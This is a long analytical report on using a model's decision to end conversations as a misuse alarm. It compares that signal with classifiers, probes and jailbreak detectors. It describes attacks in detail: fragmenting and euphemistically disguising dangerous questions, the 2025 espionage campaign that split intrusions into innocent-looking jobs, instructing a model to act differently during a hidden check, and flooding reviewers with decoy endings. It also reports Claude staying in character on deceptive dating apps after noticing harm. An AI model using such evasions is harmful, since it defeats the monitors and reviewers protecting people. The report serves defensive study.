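Classifiers that checked input and output separately could miss some attacks. Attackers could split a dangerous question into harmless-looking fragments, scatter them through a computer program, and ask the model to assemble them. They could also tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the output.

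These disguises made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

They therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but took a lot of compute, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it to select which exchanges it should check. In the final system, a probe does this first check. The table counts "high-risk" attacks, which obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

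| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computation compared with the older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

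The clearest improvement is in the amount of computation required. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4. The increase is small because a probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

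The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is only 32% from the older system in the table, and the two intermediate designs refused even less. Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues counted every refused query, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on false alarms.

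The final system also had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, but that rate is based on a single discovery in more than 1,700 hours of testing. At the older system's rate, testers would have expected about 3.7 discoveries in 198,000 attempts, and there would have been about a 12% chance of one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Nobody in the bounty program found one for the two-classifier design either, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

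The probe's training labels covered whole exchanges, but many harmful exchanges begin innocently, so a simple method would train the probe to flag innocent openings. Any alarm that must fire before a conversation ends has this problem. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the points that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't set it off.

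With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe in a collection of some 7,000 exchanges from human testers. That is far better than any result measured for models ending conversations, although the probe only had to recognize one subject. It also flagged harmless science questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so many of its false alarms would affect scientists and students.

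### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). The model's system card lists another for frontier AI development (Anthropic, 2026).

When a request sets off one of these classifiers, Anthropic's apps send it to a Claude Opus model and tell the user. The API blocks the request unless the developer has arranged for another model to answer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the refusal includes the name of the classifier that fired but arrives as a successful response, not an error, so a company that monitors only errors could miss that its customers keep setting off the cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that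 Fable 5.1 has the same categories and options for switching models.

At launch, the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic acknowledged that some of those requests were harmless but gave no false-positive rate. In a service with a million sessions a day, alarms could occur in up to 50,000 of them. Because most biology and chemistry requests set off the classifiers at launch, an alarm was better evidence of a question's subject than of the user's intent. That was acceptable for choosing which model should answer, but a reviewer looking for attackers would have had to read many harmless requests, such as homework questions. The later update that reduced switches for biology should have helped.

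The classifiers were hard to bypass. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. One outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. These tests measured whether attackers could get help from the model, not how many real attackers set off the alarm.

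Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and laborious enough that it can detect and stop them before attackers use them at scale. That could justify looking for additional signals, but better classifiers may be a more direct solution than relying on the model's choice to end a conversation.

### How detectors lose accuracy

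Attackers invent new jailbreaks, so a classifier trained on old ones gradually misses more. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

One remedy is to retrain the detector every week, but someone would have to label the new conversations. Piet and colleagues tried using the detector's own labels instead. Each week, it classified the new messages, and they trained its successor as if those labels were correct.

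| Detector | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-labelling worked as well as human labelling because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The detector could still recognize a slightly altered attack, and training on that attack helped it recognize the next alteration. But when the self-labelling detector started with only one week of human labels, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at 1% false positives, slightly fewer than a detector that was never retrained (98.0%). This is probably because a weak detector mislabels some examples and the next version learns those mistakes.

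Real attackers may also be harder to detect than those in the test. The researchers made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining different harmful requests with only 76 templates, which they sampled according to popularity on a website. They also assumed that attackers used a single message and didn't know about the detector.

Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, for attacks unlike any in the training data. When a model gives a harmful answer, software separates the user's harmful request from the surrounding text. It then puts ten other harmful requests into the same text and sends them to a test model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a universal jailbreak.

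Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The retrained detector did better overall, but active monitoring did better on two types of attack that use software to search for text that breaks a model. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 79% of one type and 51% of the other, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%.

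Endings might have a similar advantage, since a model can decide to leave because of how a conversation is going, even if the wording of the attack is new. But active monitoring retries a jailbreak to confirm that it works, and an ending provides no such check. Endings might be more useful as a source of new training data for the classifier. If reviewers found new jailbreaks in ended chats, the provider could add them to that data, as Piet and colleagues suggest for attacks found by active monitoring.

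### Comparing endings with the other alarms

| | Claude's endings | Red-flag token | Anthropic's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to the attacker | Yes | No, if the provider only records it | Yes when they block, no when they only record |
| When the alarm fires | After repeated failed redirections | During a harmful answer | Before or during the answer |
| Adjustable threshold | No | Yes | Yes |
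| API traffic | Not unless a developer adds an exit | Possible | Covered |
| Running cost | Very little computation | Very little computation | About 1% extra in the 2026 design |

An attacker can learn more from being blocked by Fable's classifiers than from Claude ending the conversation. An attacker using the API learns which category the request fell into, while the notice in a closed chat shows only that Claude ended it. A provider can avoid revealing this by having a classifier score conversations silently, as Anthropic did when it tested the 2026 system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, but then the attacker may get the answer.

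The biggest weakness of using a model's decision to end a conversation as an alarm is that it can come late. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a dangerous answer partway through, whereas a model may end the conversation several messages after giving one. The delay matters less when the provider wants to investigate the account afterwards.

API coverage depends on policy as well as software. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and other models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. Developers can give Claude an exit tool, as Mehta did, but attackers who write their own software have no reason to include one.

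The running costs in the table leave out training. A provider has to train a red-flag token into each new model and fit a probe to each model it monitors, but a separate classifier can protect several models. Endings need no training beyond what the provider already does for the feature, which is their main practical advantage.

### Measuring what endings would add

The fairest test gives reviewers a fixed number of transcripts to read and compares two ways of choosing them:

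added value = attacks found using the classifier and endings − attacks found using the classifier alone

Both searches have to use the same review budget. Otherwise, endings would look useful simply because reviewers read more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers can read 1,000 transcripts a day and start with the ones the classifier scores highest. On one day, the model ends 300 conversations, 100 of which are among the classifier's top 800.

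| Transcripts | Number | Attacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's top 800 | 800 | 380 | 47.5% |
| Classifier's next 200 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Endings among the top 800 | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| Endings outside the top 1,000 | 200 | 16 | 8% |

Of the 300 conversations the model ended, 90 were attacks. This 30% precision is three times that of the last 200 transcripts on the classifier's list, which include 20 attacks. But most of the attacks among the endings are already on that list. If reviewers replaced the last 200 transcripts with the 200 endings they wouldn't otherwise have read, they would find 396 attacks instead of 400, because only 16 of those endings are attacks. Reviewers would find more attacks this way only if the new endings included more than 20.

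No published study seems to have run this comparison for a model's choice to end a conversation. Ensign and colleagues had no labels for their real conversations, and Mehta didn't run a misuse classifier alongside the exit tool. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of other pairs of alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, a separate classifier and a combination of the two, setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. As alarms, all three would send reviewers about the same number of ordinary conversations, which is close to an equal review budget. The combination stopped substantially more attacks than either part alone. The researchers chose its weights using the same attacks they tested on, which biases the result upward, but weighting both parts equally worked almost as well. A second signal can therefore add value even when the first is already good. However, the probe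 was trained to detect the same weapons-related content as the classifier, and a model's decision to end a conversation is a much less specific signal.

Piet and colleagues measured how much active monitoring added to their retrained detector. Of the jailbreaks the detector missed, 57% produced a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught 75% of those. The detector missed only about 0.2% of 3,900 jailbreaks, so these percentages come from few cases. They are consistent with seven missed jailbreaks, four of which produced harmful answers, and active monitoring catching three of those four.

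Adding active monitoring also raised false positives from 1% to 1.1%. With 19,650 harmless queries, that is about 20 more false alarms for three more jailbreaks caught. The detector alone might have caught some of those jailbreaks at a lower threshold that also produced 20 more false alarms. Without that comparison, we don't know how much active monitoring adds at the same false-positive rate.

A provider could test endings as an alarm without knowing how common attacks are or how many escape every alarm. It would only need to label the endings outside the classifier's list and the transcripts they would replace. Small differences would take time to detect: to distinguish a precision of 8% from one of 10% by the usual statistical standards, reviewers would have to read about 3,200 transcripts of each kind, or 16 days' worth at 200 a day.

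The answer would also depend on the kind of misuse. Endings seem least likely to help with weapons, where Anthropic has specialized classifiers. Claude ended the conversation with Mehta's supposed journalist, who wanted the exact words that extremist recruiters use, a request that falls outside all of Fable's new categories. Endings could help a provider whose other classifiers also missed such requests, even if endings added nothing for biology.

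## How attackers can avoid, silence or flood the signal

Neither Mehta nor Ensign and colleagues tested an attacker who knew that ending a conversation might raise an alarm and tried to prevent that. An attacker could stay so polite that the model has no reason to end the conversation, or persuade it to continue. They could also use each ending as feedback for the next attempt, or cause so many endings that nobody can find the important ones.

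### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while the human operators mainly chose targets and approved major steps, such as using stolen passwords to move deeper into a network.

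To get past Claude's training, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. The story was plausible because companies do hire security firms to attack their systems, and the technical requests look much the same. The operators' software also divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and Claude didn't have the context that would have revealed the job's purpose.

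The story worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but doesn't say which system detected it. Anthropic's shorter summary, published under the same title, describes thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. People can't work at that speed, so the traffic as a whole could look suspicious even if each request looked ordinary.

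Endings couldn't have revealed this campaign, because Claude Code didn't have the feature yet. Even now that it does, a similar campaign would give Claude little reason to use it. The operators had no need to insult Claude, and while it complied, they had no refusals to argue with. The method has also spread. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic says it found the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

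### Attackers who never cause an ending

An attacker can also succeed quickly, before the model ends the conversation. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) simulated 7,525 attacks in which one model tried to get harmful content from another. The attacking model gradually escalated its requests over at most eight turns and could go back and try a different approach. About 70% of the attacks succeeded, after an average of 3.3 turns, and the rest used all eight turns.

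In these results, about 5,240 attacks succeeded, but only about 640 of them were among the 2,926 conversations that reached six turns. By this rough estimate, an alarm that waited until the sixth turn to see whether users persisted could catch at most 12% of successful attacks, though it could still catch every failed one.

Ozmen and Majumdar also tested whether shifts in meaning from turn to turn could give an earlier warning. Of the conversations that lasted at least six turns, 22% were successful attacks. When a classifier used the first six turns to predict which attacks would succeed, 29% to 32% of its picks were right, a modest improvement on the 22% expected from random picks. The test included no innocent conversations, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier would wrongly flag ordinary users.

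In some kinds of misuse, the person talking to the model is the victim. Anthropic describes a group of dating apps in which Claude played fake users and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operator's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and nothing in a conversation showed that the apps were charging people to talk to a machine presented as human. If Claude had ended one of these chats, a reviewer reading the transcript would have seen a lonely person talking politely.

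### Persuading the model to stay

In a few of the dating conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character. Anthropic doesn't say that Claude could end conversations in these apps, so this isn't a direct test of whether it would end them. But it suggests that playing a role can keep a model in a conversation after its reasoning has identified a problem.

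Claude isn't supposed to end a conversation with a user who may be at risk, so an attacker could also avoid triggering the alarm by pretending to be in danger.

An attacker may also be able to interfere with the check itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. One of the defenses, MELON, secretly runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model repeats any of its actions, MELON attributes them to hidden instructions. Software given details of how MELON works succeeded in 95% of its attacks by instructing the model to behave differently during the second run.

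The well-being question that Ensign and colleagues inserted after each reply could have the same weakness, because an attacker who knew about it could tell the model in advance how to answer. An exit tool involves no such question, but an attacker could still give the model reasons not to use it.

### Learning from endings and starting again

Each visible ending gives an attacker feedback. Nasr and colleagues tested attack software against four filters, giving it the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. The software succeeded in more than 90% of attacks against three of the filters and 71% against the fourth. An ending reveals less than a numerical score, but people can do well with limited feedback. On a selected set of tests, the software succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one human participant succeeded in each case.

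Anthropic's 2026 report describes an AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning and sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the techniques that worked in a larger operation. In other cases, people running political influence campaigns reworded requests that Claude had refused and carried on. If Claude had ended the conversation, they could have done the same in a new chat.

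A provider may have its best chance of catching attackers while they are still experimenting, because thousands of failed attempts are easier to notice than one polished attack. But attackers can do some of that experimenting on a model the provider doesn't monitor. *From Shield to Target* (2026), a study of attacks on the safety models that check AI agents, found that attacks developed on one open model also worked on eight others.

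Attackers who learn that a model is well defended may move to another. Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. A provider that counted alarms only on the better-defended model could mistake this switch for a fall in attacks.

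### Burying real endings and blocking other people

Attackers can easily cause endings, since Claude will end a chat when a user asks it to. In the earlier example of ten million conversations a day, the model ended 6,500, of which 500 were attacks. A team that could read 960 transcripts found about 74 of those attacks. If attackers caused extra endings that reviewers couldn't tell from the others, the team would find fewer of the attacks.

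| Decoy endings per day | Total endings | Attacks found in 960 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,500 | 74 |
| 5,000 | 11,500 | 42 |
| 20,000 | 26,500 | 18 |

Leaving out endings that the user requested would make flooding the signal harder, because the attacker would have to provoke Claude into leaving. Counting each account only once would help too, though some attackers have thousands of accounts. The team would probably notice if endings suddenly doubled, but they wouldn't know from that which ones were real attacks.

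An attacker may instead want to make someone else's conversations end. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this kind of attack on safety filters and on models that refuse harmful requests. They used software to find short pieces of text that, when added to a safe request, would make a system reject it.

| System under attack | Attacker's access | Safe requests rejected |
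|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, an open safety filter | Internal details of the filter | Over 97%, with about 30 added characters |
| Llama Guard 3 | Replies only | 51–87% |
| GPT-3.5 | Replies only | 16–53% |
| GPT-4o | Replies only | 12–16% |

The ranges mostly reflect where the researchers placed the text. The 97% figure is for text placed at the end of the request, and random placement worked less well. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defenses, which made the attack less successful but left the filters catching less than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagging more than 10% of safe ones.

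These attacks require the attacker to insert text into the victim's requests, for example by tampering with a template saved on the victim's computer or tricking the victim into downloading a malicious one. An attacker who can influence a model's training could instead teach it to refuse safe requests that contain a chosen, innocent-looking sentence. With 20 training examples, Zhang and colleagues made GPT-3.5 refuse 78% of such requests. The same method made GPT-4o refuse only 12.5%.

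The researchers measured rejections, but a model's decision to leave may be easier or harder to trigger. GPT-4o's greater resistance is somewhat encouraging, since the decision to leave also comes from the main model rather than a small filter. But models in the 2025 study left some conversations because of disgust or harmless role-play. An attacker might therefore only need to add an unpleasant subject to the victim's conversation, rather than search for a special piece of text.

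Claude once had a weakness of this kind. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that Anthropic had published a piece of text that always triggered a refusal, so that developers could test their software. Anyone who could put this text into a document or shared chat that Claude read could stop Claude from answering. The conversation then stayed blocked until someone removed the text from its history. Anthropic has since fixed this, and by May 2026 the text no longer worked.

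The same trick could protect an attacker from inspection. The security researcher Olejnik gives the example of an automated review that asks a model to assess a document. If the document contains the text, the review can stop before any checks run. A provider that used Claude to search transcripts for misuse would face a similar risk if Claude could end the review itself. An attacker could write a conversation so unpleasant that the model stopped reading it, so the provider should treat an unfinished review as an alarm.

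Checks can also fail because they take too long. The attacks in *From Shield to Target* made safety models use 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual for reasoning. In complete systems, delays grew by a factor of up to 148. One malicious document could delay other agents that shared the same safety model, and some systems let actions through unchecked when the safety model ran out of resources. The inserted well-being question could be vulnerable because it requires a separate answer after every reply. Human review has a similar problem if a provider closes alarms that nobody has read within a certain time.

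### Training that quietens the signal

A developer can weaken the alarm even without an attacker. Ensign and colleagues warn that because leaving can be unhelpful to the user, training for helpfulness may suppress signals, such as reported distress, that would otherwise lead a model to leave. They also warn that users may learn to keep the model from leaving without reducing the interactions that cause it to leave. They didn't test either risk.

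Training could suppress endings even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a developer trains a model on users' ratings, and users give low ratings when the model ends their chats. Attackers dislike endings as much as innocent users do, so correct endings get low ratings as well as mistaken ones. The model learns to end fewer chats, and complaints fall.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the training cuts false alarms from 6,000 to 3,000 a day and true alarms from 500 to 100. Innocent users are better off, but precision falls from about 8% to 3%. If both had halved, precision would have stayed the same, but the provider would still have lost 250 true alarms a day.

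A developer could avoid some of this by having reviewers judge whether each ending was justified, instead of relying on the user's rating. It could also keep a private set of attacks and innocent conversations, never train on them, and run them on every new version of the model. If a new version ended fewer of the attacks, the developer would know that the model had changed. Reviewers and test conversations cost money, and the developer would need to add new attacks as attackers changed their methods.

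Training a model to end more attacks would make its exits weaker evidence of its preferences, which were the original reason for the feature. Ensign and colleagues consider bail preferences worth studying partly because developers haven't deliberately trained models to have them. If a developer rewarded a model for leaving whenever it suspected an attack, its exits might make a better alarm, but they would become the output of another misuse classifier.

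### Hidden signals, random review and account records

A provider could hide the signal by recording the model's choice to leave but keeping the chat open. As with a hidden red-flag token, the attacker wouldn't see the alarm but might keep receiving answers. The model would also have to stay in a conversation that the feature was supposed to let it leave. A later ban could still reveal that something had raised an alarm, although a delay would make it harder for the attacker to work out which message did.

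Keeping the signal secret helps, but probably not enough to depend on. The attack software that Nasr and colleagues used succeeded 95% of the time when it had information on how MELON's hidden check worked, and 76% of the time when it had none. In the second case, it found some of the successful attacks by chance. Secrecy also doesn't help against an operator who never gives the model a reason to end the conversation.

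Random human review of conversations that stayed open could reveal attacks the alarm missed, but it takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. In the example of ten million conversations, about one open conversation in 20,000 is a missed attack. Reading 1,000 of them a day at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, and the team would find about one missed attack every 20 days. If reviewers sampled only from the 100,000 conversations another filter had picked out, they would find about five a day, assuming the filter had caught all the attacks.

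The reviewers would also have to recognize an attack. In the espionage campaign, a reviewer who read a single job might have seen only a routine security test, as Claude did. To uncover a campaign like that, reviewers would need to read related sessions together, which would slow each review and expose more of innocent users' private conversations.

Account records are more promising here because they can show a pattern across many sessions, and opening a new chat doesn't erase them. But an attacker can spread the activity over several accounts. Anthropic describes someone in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 while producing fake news. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. If an attacker caused 100 endings, 29 accounts would average three or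 four each, but most of 5,000 accounts would have none.

A provider can look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar requests. Alibaba made this harder by using disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese AI companies, so a record that linked the accounts correctly could still combine the activity of several organizations. Stolen access keys cause a similar problem. Anthropic found one attacker who switched between several stolen keys to blend in with their legitimate owners. Keeping account records also means storing suspicions about many people who have done nothing wrong.

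### Detection rates when attackers know about the alarm

A detection rate measured on attackers who don't know about an alarm doesn't apply to those who do. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses, most of which had originally been reported to let almost no attacks succeed. After the researchers adapted their attacks, success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defenses. One model trained to resist hidden instructions had allowed only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

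For a provider with both kinds of attacker, the overall detection rate is an average:

overall rate = share who know × rate for those who know + share who don't × rate for those who don't

Suppose the model ends 50% of attacks by people who don't know about the alarm, as in Mehta's test of persistent harmful requests, but only 5% of attacks by those who do. The second figure is invented, though it is similar to what was left of the weakest defenses after the attackers adapted. With 1,000 attacks and 6,000 false alarms a day, the results would be:

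| Share of attacks by people who know | Overall detection rate | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 500 | 8% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 275 | 4% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 95 | 2% |

The missed attacks would probably also be more serious on average, because a well-funded group has more reason to study the alarm than someone trying a jailbreak out of curiosity.

Assuming a drop to 5% could be too pessimistic for ordinary users. Nasr and colleagues allowed attackers large amounts of computing power, and they didn't test a model's choice to leave as a defense. They think filters remain useful against unsophisticated attackers. Endings could be useful in the same way, as long as the provider doesn't assume that a rate measured on careless attackers applies to everyone.

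To measure the rate for informed attackers, a provider could show testers the exact instructions for the exit tool and pay them for each harmful answer they obtained without the model ending the conversation. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers details of the defenses for this reason. The provider should record how many attempts each success took, since an alarm that attackers can eventually avoid may still detect them while they practice. It would have to repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions changed. A good result would show only that these testers had failed, and someone with more time might still succeed.

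## When security teams act on alerts and when they ignore them

When a model ends a conversation and raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether to act on it. Analysts in corporate security operations centers have long made similar decisions about signs of break-ins to their companies' computers. Some teams have let large thefts continue after their software flagged the intruders, while others have uncovered attacks by checking an alert that usually has an innocent explanation.

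### From first look to closure

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centers and found that they handled alerts in much the same way. Antivirus programs, network monitors and other tools produce the alerts. A central system collects these alerts and computer logs, and raises an alarm when they match a rule the analysts have set. An analyst then decides whether the alarm is real.

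Whether a security team acts on an alert often depends on facts the software doesn't have. In one case, analysts spent time investigating heavy traffic from a customer's network to another company before they looked into the two businesses and found that the customer had recently bought the other company. Another team was puzzled by a surge of unusual network traffic until it learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. The networking staff, who sat next to the analysts, didn't know about it either.

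If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, they escalate the alarm to a senior colleague or to the customer. Many teams have a "playbook", a written procedure for whom to contact and what to do. Some centers monitor other companies' networks for a fee and have no authority to disconnect anything, so they notify the customer, who handles the response. Analysts also review old alarms and adjust the rules that produced too many useless ones.

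Incentives can distort these decisions. Analysts who work for outside customers tend to escalate anything suspicious because they fear looking incompetent or being fined. But some centers judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals.

Experienced staff also misjudge alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations center real alarms from that center and asked which ones pointed to a security problem. The employees were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct reason, which makes their decisions hard for a colleague to check.

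The team in the earlier example read 960 transcripts of ended conversations, 74 of which were attacks. If its reviewers were also right 83% of the time, for attacks and innocent conversations alike, they would recognize about 61 of the attacks but escalate about 151 innocent conversations. Only 29% of the escalated conversations would then be attacks.

### False alarms and benign triggers

Before the interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the paper's title is one interviewed analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false positives. The analyst said the team had to check the alarms anyway. Estimates from survey respondents varied. One said that one in 100 alerts was a real threat, and another said 50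 in 200.

The interviewees said people use "false positive" for two kinds of alarm. In a false alarm, the tool reports a security event that didn't happen, whereas in a benign trigger, the tool correctly reports what it was designed to detect. One interviewee's tools kept finding outdated versions of Java, a common programming platform. The versions really were vulnerable, but many companies knew that and kept using them. The interviewees said most of the alarms they called false positives were benign triggers.

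One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an attack alarm. The analysts couldn't switch off the alarm, because a real attack might contain the same words.

A provider would need the same distinction for conversation endings, because the remedies differ. If a model mistakes a harmless fantasy game for a jailbreak, better training might prevent the error. But if a researcher pastes in a real jailbreak to test it, the model has recognized it correctly, so better recognition won't remove the alarm. The provider needs to know who the researcher is, which the model may be unable to tell from the chat.

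Many alerts also come from real attacks that fail. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts that one center received over four years, or about 79,000 a day. As the title suggests, an alert can point to a failed attempt. A model would often end conversations over failed attempts too, so a reviewer who looked only for harmful answers would miss many of them.

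The distinction may also explain why studies disagree. Alahmadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. Those analysts could have received just as many useless alarms if they didn't count benign triggers as false positives. However, Alahmadi and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own contacts, and five of the seven centers were in the UK, so their sample may not be typical.

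The researchers drew five properties of a useful alarm from the interviews. It should be reliable, explain why it fired, help analysts investigate with their own reasoning, adapt to each organization, and include context such as what a computer is for and when its owner works. One analyst learned about a customer's working hours after finding no traffic on a Friday, which turned out to be a day off where the customer was based.

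The interviewees cared a great deal about explanations. Several complained about commercial tools that gave a one-sentence description and hid the detection logic. One couldn't have "really high respect" for a tool without being able to see why it had fired. The interviewees trusted alarms more when they combined several sources, especially if the interviewees had written the rules themselves. A note that a model ended a conversation is closer to the one-sentence description. The transcript gives the reviewer much more to work with, but it doesn't show which part of the conversation caused the model to end it.

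### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People who receive many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested it in 1995 by giving students a demanding task and interrupting them with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were genuine.

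If reviewers behaved this way, false alarms would reduce the number of attacks they acted on. Suppose a model's endings correctly flag 500 attacks. The reviewers would act on about 250 of them if the endings had 50% precision, but only about 40 if they had 8% precision.

Matching the response rate to the precision is usually a poor strategy. If the alarms all look alike, a reviewer should follow up every one when

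precision × value of catching an attack > cost of checking an alarm

and none when the reverse is true. At 8% precision, checking is worthwhile if catching an attack is worth more than 12.5 checks. Stopping someone from building a weapon would easily meet that condition, but stopping someone from writing an insulting poem might not.

Unlike the students, who had another task to do, security analysts are employed to look at alarms, so they may keep opening ones they no longer expect to be real, as the interviewee with the 99% estimate did. But they may read them carelessly, and a provider that only counted how many transcripts its reviewers had opened wouldn't notice.

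People sometimes rely too much on a poor alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon for a reliability threshold of about 75%, below which people may continue to depend on an automated aid even when they would do better to ignore it. Above the threshold, an aid that is more reliable than the person improves their combined performance, but usually by less than if the person had just followed the aid.

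The paper also expresses the threshold as a sensitivity, written d′, of 1.35. This measures how far apart the aid's internal scores are for real events and innocent ones, in standard deviations. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and the aid puts its cutoff halfway between them, then

reliability = Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. Φ(0.675) is 0.75, so an aid at the threshold would catch 75% of real events and wrongly flag 25% of innocent ones.

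The threshold doesn't directly apply to an alarm for rare attacks. Reliability counts every correct judgment, including correct decisions to do nothing. In the example of ten million conversations a day, the endings were wrong about only 6,500 conversations, so they were more than 99.9% reliable even though their precision was 8%. A model that never ended a conversation would make only 1,000 errors and be even more reliable, but it would catch no attacks. Reviewers see only the conversations that set off the alarm, so their trust probably depends more on its precision than on its reliability.

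People can also underuse a good aid because they distrust it. McCarley (2020) gave people an aid with a sensitivity of 3, which would make it right about 93% of the time with the cutoff in the middle. The aid also displayed how certain it was. People using it performed much less efficiently than pairs of human collaborators, and McCarley concluded that they strongly underused it. So even if endings become more precise, a provider can't assume that reviewers will immediately trust them more.

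Obvious errors can change how much people rely on an aid, according to the same paper that describes the 75% threshold. This could be a particular problem when conversation endings serve as alarms. A reviewer who finds that a flagged chat is about an old tuna sandwich may take the next alarm less seriously, even if the model is usually right about attacks.

### Alert fatigue and ranking

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and trust in people who receive many alarms that reveal no threat. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, proposes measuring it by the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. A team that read 960 of 6,500 ended conversations would leave 85% undecided. The survey also proposes measuring the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious.

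Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested whether ranking could help analysts find real attacks sooner. At one company, six detection rules produced 15,060 alerts in a week, from just one of several security tools. The researchers ranked alerts on five assumptions about what makes one more likely to be real:

- The rule's author gave it a high severity level.
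- Many alerts affect the same computer or user within a short time.
- Several different rules fire together.
- The rule rarely fires.
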